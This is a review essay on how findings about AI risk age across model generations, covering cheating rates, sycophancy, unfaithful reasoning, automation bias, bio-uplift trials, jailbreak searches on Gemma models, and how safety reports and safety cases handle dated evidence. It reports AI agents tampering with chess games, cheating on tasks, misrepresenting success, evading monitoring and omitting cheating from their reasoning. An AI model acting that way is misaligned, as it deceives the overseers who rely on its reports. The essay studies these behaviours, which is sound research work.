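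The paper also proposes a mechanism for the behaviour. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. This mechanism should last as long as developers train on such ratings, even if they suppress the behaviour in particular models.

Claims that models cannot do something are the most fragile, since a single new model can overturn one.

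### Cheating on tasks

Systems that learn by trial and error sometimes find a way to score well without doing what their designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an early example, in which an agent was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race, yet it scored an average of 20% more than human players.

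Language models do something similar. In 2025, Palisade Research asked models to beat a chess program too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 36% of its 123 runs, and the later o3 tampered with it in 88%.

By 2026, researchers were finding widespread cheating by AI models. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tested on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat at least sometimes. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or the rules forbid it. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than capability.

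Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that 21 of 22 models cheated on another set of cybersecurity tasks. They cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs. Two earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. The three figures are not comparable enough to measure how much the models changed, because the audits covered different models and used different methods, and the 0.3% figure counts failed runs as well as successful ones.

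The rate also depends heavily on the situation, so no single figure describes how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could have copied anyone. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

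Misbehavior may also be less common in ordinary work than in tests, which researchers often build to make cheating possible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%.

The best comparison of current models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. It put 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's models varied widely, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. A reviewer who quoted the worst figure as the rate for "AI agents" would overstate the best model's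 rate almost eightyfold, even though both figures come from the same test in the same month.

The mechanism has persisted for a decade, in systems as different as a game-playing agent and a language model. The evidence for the tendency covers a shorter period, because the game-playing agent and today's agents never faced the same task, and tests of language-model agents mostly date from 2025 onward. Whether the tendency still holds for GPT-6.2 Astra depends on what rate matters for a given use. A rate of 0.8% may be tolerable for an agent that tidies a spreadsheet under supervision, but it would mean about 8,000 incidents in a million unsupervised runs.

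### Sycophancy

Like the first tests of sycophancy, the newest large one found that models favor the user's view. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and mentioned leaning toward one option. Every model gave more arguments for that option than against it. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments had changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.766). The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones.

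A small weakness of the flat trend is that its most recent points come from a different judge. Conlon and Schwardmann used Claude Sonnet 4 to count the arguments, but Anthropic retired it during the study, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the models they added after April 2026. If the new judge counts more strictly, a small rise could have gone unnoticed. The change of judge is very unlikely to have altered the main result, since all 102 models leaned in the same direction.

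Sycophancy can vary between generations of one model family even when there is no trend across the whole market. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave 350 prompts to eight Gemini models from three generations and had another language model score the responses from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Without special instructions, the averages were 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. A reviewer who compared only the first two generations would have reported that sycophancy was getting worse, and one who compared only the latest two would have reported that it was improving. Across all three generations, sycophancy rose and then fell to close to its original level.

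Keough's scores should be read with some caution because the main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested. The human check was weak too, since the five raters included Keough and three family members. But he ran all the models on the same prompts within about two months, so differences in the test are unlikely to explain the rise and fall.

Sycophancy is also easy to reduce. A short instruction to put truth above agreement lowered average sycophancy across all of Keough's models from 2.21 to 1.16. A company's product may include such an instruction, so testing the product could give a very different result from testing the bare model.

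The proposed mechanism has held up less well. In the preference data that Sharma and colleagues studied, no single feature of a response, including agreement with the user, changed the chance that people preferred it by more than about 6%. When they optimised responses to score highly on a model trained on such preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Conlon and Schwardmann had people chat with an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic version. People found the sycophantic one slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Users may like some agreement without wanting more and more of it, which would fit the lack of a trend since 2024.

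"Sycophancy" also covers more behaviours than it did in 2023. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes newer benchmarks that measure how quickly a model gives in to repeated pressure and how far it flatters a user's self-image. A model could improve on one of these and get worse on another. The evidence therefore supports the general claim that models still favour the user's side, but not that any particular form of sycophancy has stayed the same. None of these newer studies repeats the test that gave 98% for Claude 1.3.

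### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that people who monitor models can't fully rely on the reasoning many models write out before they answer. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The cues cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. Only one of 426 explanations for answers that followed the cue mentioned it.

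Later tests used reasoning models, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which one denied having seen a hint that had changed its answer. The usual measure is:

admission rate = answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / answers that the hint changed

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported admission rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a successor of R1, had the highest rate.

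Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure for the same model. DeepSeek may have updated the model behind the name, but the two teams more likely used different questions or scored the answers differently. In other work, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers, and the admission rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The fair comparison is between R1 and its successor in the same study, where the rate rose from 74.8% to 89.9%. Comparing the successor with the earlier R1 figure would suggest that reasoning became much more honest within a year, but much of that difference probably comes from measurement.

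The result also depends on which text one reads. By a simple keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they showed the user. A monitor with access to the full reasoning would catch far more than a user.

Some researchers dispute that the admission rate measures faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. An explanation may give some of the true reasons for an answer and omit others, as people's explanations often do. The objection matters less for safety monitoring, where an omission can be harmful even if the rest of the reasoning is true. AISI found that models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

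The tendency has persisted from the first generation of chat models to those of 2026, both in tests with artificial hints and in more realistic tasks. A rate measured for a single model is not very reliable unless the same study also tested an older model for comparison.

### People who trust machines too much

Research on over-trust in automation predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a task leaves the human operator watching for rare failures, which people do badly, and weakens the skills needed to take over. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured over-trust in a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid failed to give a warning, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of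 the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

Experiments with language models suggest the same. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six cases. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, and those who got sound advice scored 84.9%. The gap doesn't measure over-trust alone, because the second group also had better help. A third group with no AI advice would have shown how much harm the errors did. But the doctors had been taught to use AI critically, and many still failed to correct its errors.

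People change slowly, but the machines they trust do not, and a more accurate machine may make its rare errors even harder to notice.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is a reason not to take this too far. In it, 1,500 people made decisions with and without AI advice after stating which way they leaned. Although the advice favoured each person's leaning, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, it made people more accurate. Even the extra-sycophantic version didn't push people further apart than no advice did. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, 82.3% of whom had predicted that sycophantic advice would push people apart.

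The two kinds of experiment are compatible. Experiments that plant errors show how people respond to wrong advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann tested the advice current models normally give, which is mostly informative. A reviewer can say that people still miss errors in automated advice, but not that the advice makes their decisions worse overall. There is strong evidence that models remain sycophantic, but only weak evidence for one of the harms people most often expect from sycophancy.

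### Findings that expired or reversed

Bigger language models usually do better, but early researchers found tasks on which they did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes a public contest that collected 11 such tasks. In one, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes. Wei et al., in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, retested all 11 on models trained with up to five times as much computation. As the models grew, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, while on six others it fell and then rose.

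The original measurements were correct for the models that existed at the time. Any mistake was in extrapolating the trend beyond those models. A form of inverse scaling can still appear within a generation. Keough found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.94 against 1.71, averaged over all instructions), but the order was reversed in Gemini 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). Model size therefore did not reliably predict sycophancy, even within one family.

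The other important case is whether language models give people meaningful help with biological threats, which two studies tested in January 2024. The research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and those of teams with only the internet. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, which had 100 participants, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts without it. The same difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

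These results showed only that any help from the models tested was too small for trials of that size to detect reliably. Many people took them to mean that the models provided no real help, but OpenAI presented its own result as a reason for more research.

Later trials are less reassuring, though they don't all agree. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that participants in a planning trial averaged 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. The company released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them.

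Results from laboratory work were different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, in which 5.2% of those with language models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only four people in the first group and five in the second completed the tasks, so the trial can't exclude a moderate effect in either direction. The models were also from mid-2025, and newer versions have since been released.

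The conclusion from early 2024 therefore no longer holds for written and computer-based tasks. Nobody has clearly overturned it for practical laboratory work, but the best evidence there is again a null result from models that developers have since replaced. A review that cited only the two early studies would be badly out of date, while citing only the highest later figure would hide the difference between giving a good answer and succeeding in a laboratory.

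### Change within model families

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested whether safety improves steadily from one model to its successor, using four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. An automated search looked for prompts that would get a harmful response from each model, and another language model judged the responses. Mitra ran the search three times per model and also tried 400 harmful requests without any search.

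| Measure | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses after the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Responses that were not refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmful responses without the search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worst and Gemma 4 did best on all three measures. Every search on Gemma 3 found more harmful responses than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. These differences are not statistically significant, because three runs per model are too few. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them completely separate the high results from the low ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

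The first version of Mitra's paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success for the search, although many were harmless. This made the rates two to three times as high as the corrected ones. The corrected rates still depend on the judge. When a larger model checked 46 responses that the judge had labelled harmful, it agreed on only 34. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the differences between generations could partly reflect size.

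Mitra's results also show that a bridge test can underestimate a model's vulnerability if it only reruns old prompts. When he reused the prompts from the Gemma 3 searches on Gemma 4, only 2.4% produced a harmful response, while a new search on Gemma 4 reached 12.3%. When the question is whether a determined person can get harmful answers from a model, a retest should repeat the search, because the old prompts are specific to the old model.

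Other model families look steadier. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models with fixed sets of harmless and harmful prompts. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the refusal rate for harmless prompts on one benchmark rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation tested, and their unsafe responses became slightly less common.

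The results may have been stable partly because the test was easy. When a model responds unsafely to almost none of the prompts, there is little room for a later model to differ. A search like Mitra's might have found larger changes. There were also too few generations for statistical significance, and the Llama comparison ends with a model from 2024. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that one model may represent its family reasonably well as long as the developer keeps the same training aims, but they can't say whether that will continue.

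The Gemma, Gemini and Llama results are a reason not to assume that a new model is safer than its predecessor or behaves like it. Developers change their training methods without publishing the details, so outsiders usually can't predict which releases will depart from the earlier pattern. Studies of the previous generation can suggest what to test, but the new model still needs to be tested.

### Which findings get retested

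The old and new results support modest claims. A reviewer can cite both the first study and the latest to say that language models have favoured their users' views since at least 2023, but shouldn't write that models give in to a challenge 98% of the time. Rates drift so much that, under the weighting formula for old data, an old rate deserves almost no weight as an estimate for a current model. An old demonstration is still good evidence that a behaviour is possible and that testers should look for it.

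Even modest claims about which findings have held rely on a selected group, because researchers tend to retest results that are famous, easy to repeat or visible in the products they use. Suppose that half of 100 findings from 2023 still hold, and that researchers retest 40% of those, because they keep running into the behaviour, but only 10% of the rest. They would retest 20 findings that hold and 5 that don't. Anyone who judged by the retests would conclude that 80% of the findings from 2023 had lasted, when only half had.

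Selection can also favor findings that are less likely to last. Researchers may retest a famous result because they expect to overturn it, and developers have more reason to fix a well-known problem. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it was too sycophantic. A less famous flaw might have stayed in the product for years. So it isn't clear whether retested findings are more or less durable than the rest.

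Cheating, sycophancy and incomplete reasoning have persisted across model generations. Until someone reruns a representative sample of old safety studies, including the obscure ones, this is evidence about those three problems and much weaker evidence about a 2023 finding that nobody has studied since.

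## How do expert reports and policy briefs on AI risk choose evidence by date?

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official summary of evidence on AI risk, so its writers' choices about dates can carry over into any policy brief that relies on it. Governments commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The latest edition sets a closing date for its evidence but no starting date, so its rules don't exclude old studies. New evidence still has an advantage, for example through late additions, lists of what has changed and the choice of which risks to cover.

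### Six criteria and no dates

Some of the research that the interim report needed had not been through peer review, because the field was moving too fast. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, accepted such work but committed the writers to citing only "high-quality sources". He listed six signs of quality:

- The source makes an original contribution that advances the field.
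- It engages thoroughly with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically.
- It is clear about the limitations of those methods.
- It has influenced other scientists.

Two of these criteria depend on a paper's date, although none mentions it. The last favours older work, because a paper from last month has hardly had time to become influential. Originality favours newer work. Rerunning a 2023 experiment on a current model and getting the same result may not seem very original, but a reviewer needs such reruns to know whether the finding still holds.

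The list also does not specify whether a source must meet all six criteria. A model card, the document in which a company describes its new model, would often fail several, since companies seldom use model cards to survey the literature or answer objections. But on release day it may be the only evidence about the model. The introduction to the 2026 edition gives the closing date but no list of quality criteria.

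The interim report had one rule that could have excluded older evidence. It covered AI at least as capable as the best models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. Applied strictly, this rule would have excluded studies of weaker systems, but the report sensibly used evidence on narrow AI, which does only one task or a few similar ones, where relevant to the risks.

### Evidence that arrives after the deadline

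Writing on the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) wrote in the report that o3 had reached a level on one test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

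He dealt with the results in a separate note at the front and asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the authors assessed the risks. He also noted that nobody outside OpenAI had information on how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world tasks. This is a good way to handle late evidence because readers can see what the authors knew in early December and what came later, and the authors didn't rush to rewrite the whole report over one set of test scores.

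The weakness of such notes is that they are likely to cover only striking news. Suppose that, in the weeks before publication, a company announces a record score and a university team fails to reproduce a well-known safety result. Everyone in the field will hear about the record within a day. The failed replication might matter more to a policymaker, but the chair may not know about it, and it would look odd at the front of an official report.

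In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues published the first Key Update, a supplement to the yearly report. It covers only the areas that had changed most, so readers can't tell whether a missing area had stayed the same or the writers hadn't looked at it again.

For the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, with a few exceptions. The reference list includes a technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, which its developer posted in December, and a 2026 study of possible futures by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which worked with the writers on that part of the report. At least two journal articles also have 2026 issue dates, although they probably appeared online earlier. These exceptions do no harm, but they show that a cut-off needs a rule about which of a paper's dates counts.

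The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, leaves a longer gap between its literature cutoff and publication. Its 2021 report on the physical science covered literature accepted for publication by 31 January 2021 and came out on 9 August, a gap of just over six months, compared with about two months for the AI report. A long gap gives reviewers time to check the text against a fixed body of evidence. The IPCC loses little by waiting because the climate doesn't change much in six months, but an AI report with the same gap could miss a generation of models.

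Both bodies set a latest date for evidence, whereas rapid reviews that limit evidence by date usually set an earliest one. A latest date is much less likely to exclude durable findings, because everything published before it remains eligible. It also makes it harder for authors to include a convenient late result while ignoring an inconvenient one, as long as they apply the date to both.

### What counts as a development

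The 2026 edition opens with a list of key developments since the previous edition. Capabilities have improved, and more of the improvement now comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. People have adopted AI quickly. Concern about biological weapons has grown, and so has the evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. Safety testing before release has become harder, and more companies have published safety frameworks.

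All seven items lead with a change, though some briefly mention what has stayed the same. None covers employment, where the main finding was that little had happened. Bengio and colleagues report in the executive summary that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, with some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in jobs such as writing. Their October update had listed the limited effect on the labour market among its five highlights, so a list of highlights can include a finding of no change if the writers treat it as news.

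The sections of the 2026 edition are better at this. Each has an "Updates" part, which covers developments since January 2025 and can include confirmation of earlier findings. For example, the section on human autonomy reports that evidence of people relying too much on generative AI has accumulated. But a busy official is more likely to read the one-page list than these updates, and the facts in a policy brief may well come from that list too.

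### The risks that left the report

The 2026 edition of Bengio's report also covers fewer risks, with eight sections on particular risks compared with 13 in the January 2025 edition. Bias, privacy, environmental effects, copyright, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research no longer have their own sections. The only new section is on human autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues explain that the new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They chose this focus because scientific understanding is most limited there, so policymakers most need a careful assessment, and because other bodies, in particular the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, are also examining the broader effects of AI.

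Someone who read only the 2026 edition would miss several points from the interim report. In it, Bengio described bias in general-purpose AI as a well-evidenced but unsolved problem. He warned that users could extract personal information from a model's training data, and that one fault could disrupt many banks or hospitals at once if they all relied on a few AI systems. He also reported that AI's energy use was rising with no sign of slowing.

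Neither reason for the narrower focus implies that these problems have gone away. A footnote lists four of the missing topics, but a reader who skips it might assume that experts no longer worry about them. The first reason also creates a problem for policymakers. They can act most confidently on the risks that researchers understand best, so a report that drops a risk once the evidence is solid becomes less useful to them.

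The second reason is stronger, because no report can cover everything and two international panels shouldn't spend their time assessing the same studies. But dividing the studies between them works only if policymakers read both reports.

The writers didn't apply the first reason strictly, since they kept scams and fake intimate images even though they describe these harms as well documented. They also selected by topic, not publication date, so this isn't recency selection in the strict sense. It can have a similar effect, because long-established problems tend to have older literature.

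### How new are the references?

The 2026 edition has 1,451 references, numbered mostly in the order the text first cites them. The table below shows 143 of them, every fifth reference from number 5 to 715. They come from the chapters on capabilities and the sections on risk as far as loss of control. The later references, on topics such as employment and risk management, might have a different mix of dates.

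An asterisk marks a reference that Bengio and colleagues call industry-affiliated, meaning that a for-profit AI company published it or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with one.

| Year of publication | References | Share of sample | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 77 | 53.8% | 27 (35%) |
| 2024 | 38 | 26.6% | 8 (21%) |
| 2023 or earlier | 28 | 19.6% | 3 (11%) |

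So more than half of the references were at most a little over a year old when the report came out. Only 13 of the 143 date from before 2022, and five from before 2016. This means 3.5% of the references were more than ten years old, compared with about 17% of citations in papers on natural language processing.

This doesn't show that the writers overlooked good older work. The field has grown fast, and a report on the most capable models has to cite documents about those models. The list also includes the January 2025 edition, which covers much of the earlier literature. The writers also cited old ideas where they wanted them. Three consecutive references, in the sample or just outside it, are to works by Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and the last two date from the 1960s.

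The asterisks suggest that preferring new evidence has a hidden drawback, which is greater reliance on company documents. Of the references from 2025 and 2026, 35% have an asterisk, compared with 17% of earlier ones. If the difference were due to chance, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. Many of the new company documents are model cards and launch announcements, for which no independent substitute existed yet. But the gap remains (32% compared with 14%) without the first 39 references, which mostly come from a table of example AI systems.

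Inconsistent labelling may explain part of the gap. The preprint of the DeepSeek-R1 paper has an asterisk in the list, but the version in *Nature* doesn't. Four of the sample's references from 2022 to 2024 also lack one, although most of their authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind. If these five references had asterisks, the figures would be 36% for the newest references and 23% for the rest, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

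The evidence that newer references come more often from industry is suggestive at best, but it still gives reviewers a reason to check who wrote the studies that remain after a date restriction. In this sample, keeping only the references from 2025 and 2026 would raise the share marked with an asterisk from 27% to 35%.

### Is the evidence on automation bias "early"?

Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary of the 2026 edition that "early evidence" suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, or over-trust in automated output. Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, but a reader might conclude from this wording that they discovered it recently.

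The full section on human autonomy gives a better account. It discusses the bias under the heading "Automation bias persists with new AI tools", which presents it as an old finding that still holds. The section cites research on conventional automation in aviation and monitoring tasks. It also draws on work outside AI for possible remedies, such as making people more accountable for their decisions.

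It then cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The older studies make it less likely that this result is a quirk of one experiment, and the new experiment shows that the problem extends to a tool the earlier researchers never tested.

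The writers therefore did use the older research, but the summary left most of it out. "Early" fairly describes the evidence on critical thinking, which includes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. It also fairly describes the evidence on automation bias with chatbots specifically. But the summary puts both findings in one sentence, and a policymaker who read only that sentence might wait for more evidence of automation bias in general, which was already well established.

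The section also makes it hard to tell how old a particular study is. It cites "one study", with a reference number, for the finding that writing with a chatbot shifted people's opinions towards those the chatbot suggested. The study's date, 2023, appears only in the reference list. The finding may well hold for current chatbots, but readers could judge this better if the sentence named the year and the model.

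### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Bengio and colleagues write in the key developments of the February 2026 edition that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Their October update had given a figure of over two hours, up from 18 minutes. A reader who compared the two might think that agents had become much worse between October and February.

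Putting the two figures on one chart would show a decline that never happened, because they appear to use different success rates. The October figure is a "50% time horizon", the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. "Reliably" presumably means a much higher success rate, which agents can reach only on shorter tasks.

Both figures describe fast growth, and each implies a doubling time:

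doubling time = 12 months / log₂(new length / old length)

This gives 12 / log₂(120/18), or about 4.4 months, for the October figures and 12 / log₂(30/10), or about 7.6 months, for the February figures. Both are upper limits, because the new length in October was "over" two hours and the old length in February was "under" 10 minutes.

At the October rate, two hours would become eight in under nine months, by the summer of 2026. Even at the slower February rate, half an hour would become an hour and a half within a year. By December 2026, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A policy brief that still gave half an hour as the current figure would be badly wrong, even though an authoritative report had published that figure ten months earlier.

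Other statements went out of date at different rates. In May 2024, Bengio found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Both reports stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in the way some experts fear.

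The two reports' agreement on loss of control is less informative than it looks, because "current" refers to different systems in each. The first sentence is about models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and the second is about models from 2025. Neither covers the models of December 2026. A brief that quotes either sentence should replace "current systems" with a date.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

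Recency selection can make the dilemma worse because it favors quick studies over slow ones. Researchers can measure whether doctors lose skills by using AI only after months, and by then the doctors may have a newer model. If policymakers accept only evidence on the latest models, they will have very little information on how the models affect their users, though plenty on what the models can do.

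People can also choose evidence by date to support a policy they already prefer. On biological weapons, an official who opposes new rules could cite the interim report, in which Bengio found no clear evidence that AI gave more help than the internet did. An official who wants new rules could cite the 2026 edition, which notes that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards.

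Both officials would be quoting accurately but leaving something out. The 2024 finding concerned models that companies have since replaced, and the companies added the 2025 safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that their models would help novices.

People can also use newer evidence to argue for delay, such as the recent finding of no effect on overall employment. The case for action can rest on older evidence, as when someone cites an old demonstration of harmful behaviour without checking whether the developer has fixed it.

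The most effective way to delay action is to reject new evidence as too recent and older evidence as out of date. Suppose that a government ignores any safety study until another team has replicated it, which takes 18 months, and also dismisses any study of a model more than a year old. Each rule sounds careful, but together they exclude every study, because the model is too old by the time the result has been replicated. The government would never have enough evidence to act, however dangerous the models were.

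## When is evidence too old for a safety case?

A developer writing a safety case has to show that one particular system is safe. An old test result may be good evidence about that system or almost no evidence, depending on what has changed since the test. The date of the test is only a rough guide to whether the result still applies.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, divide a case into three main elements. Claims assert that the system has some property, evidence is factual material such as test results, and arguments are the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. A claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so developers break it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

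Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to book appointments and needs to show that it won't tell patients how much medicine to take. One small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When patients ask about doses, the chatbot gives advice in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Testers asked about doses in 3,000 conversations and never got any advice |
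| Argument | With no failures in 3,000 attempts, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Side claim | The testers used the same chatbot as the patients will, and asked in similar ways |

A side claim explains why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their own outlines to keep them short, but they say a real case has to state and justify them. Old evidence usually fails because the side claim no longer holds. If the hospital replaces the chatbot's model, the 3,000 conversations still took place and the arithmetic is still correct, but the side claim is false.

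A reviewer asking whether chatbots in general give dosing advice could still use the 3,000 conversations as one result among many. The hospital can use them only if it can show that they apply to its current chatbot. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "substitution", because it replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. The substitution needs its own side claim, that the old and new models respond similarly to questions about doses.

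They also recommend writing down "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a complaint from a patient who did get dosing advice. An undercutting defeater is only a reason for doubt, such as a change of model since the test. The passing of a year is not an undercutting defeater by itself.

### Changed inputs instead of age

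Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed a way to find outdated evidence automatically. Engineers would give each item of evidence a version number and an "input manifest", a list of everything they used to produce it, with the version of each input. Evidence with inputs a₁ to aₙ, in versions v₁ to vₙ, is out of date if

current version of aᵢ > vᵢ for at least one input i

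Their example is a system that monitors fuel in heavy road vehicles, where an empty tank is dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes. The engineers had analysed the software's design to check that its five parts could never get stuck waiting for each other. Suppose an engineer later merges the part that estimates the fuel level with the part that warns the driver, and updates the pages of the safety case that describe what those parts do. The engineer may not remember the earlier analysis, which belongs to a different branch of the argument. But the manifest for that analysis lists version 1.0 of the design, and the design is now at version 1.1, so a program could flag the analysis as suspect.

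The check could also follow chains of evidence. Engineers might test how long a component lasts, use the result in an analysis of how the system could fail, and use that analysis to calculate the chance of an accident. If someone changes the component, the accident calculation is suspect too, even though its manifest doesn't mention the component.

By this test, a ten-year-old analysis is current if none of its inputs have changed, and yesterday's analysis is out of date if the design changed this morning. A date restriction would wrongly exclude the first and include the second. Jaradat and Graydon point out that programmers have long used the same idea to decide which parts of a program to rebuild. They had not implemented it for safety cases, and left the question of whether it is practical or useful to future work.

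For AI, the test is almost too sensitive. The model is an input to every test of its behaviour, so each new model makes all the old results suspect, whether the developer has made a small adjustment or trained a much more capable system. A strict check would even flag some evidence about the newest model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, several results on biological weapons come from an earlier snapshot, taken during training and without the model's usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic describes the snapshot used in the experts' tests as representative, which is a side claim about two versions of the same model.

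The test questions and software are inputs as well. Anthropic had recently updated a virology test to work with newer models' reasoning settings. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Their ranking reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, but someone who unknowingly compared scores from different versions could mistake them for a change in the models.

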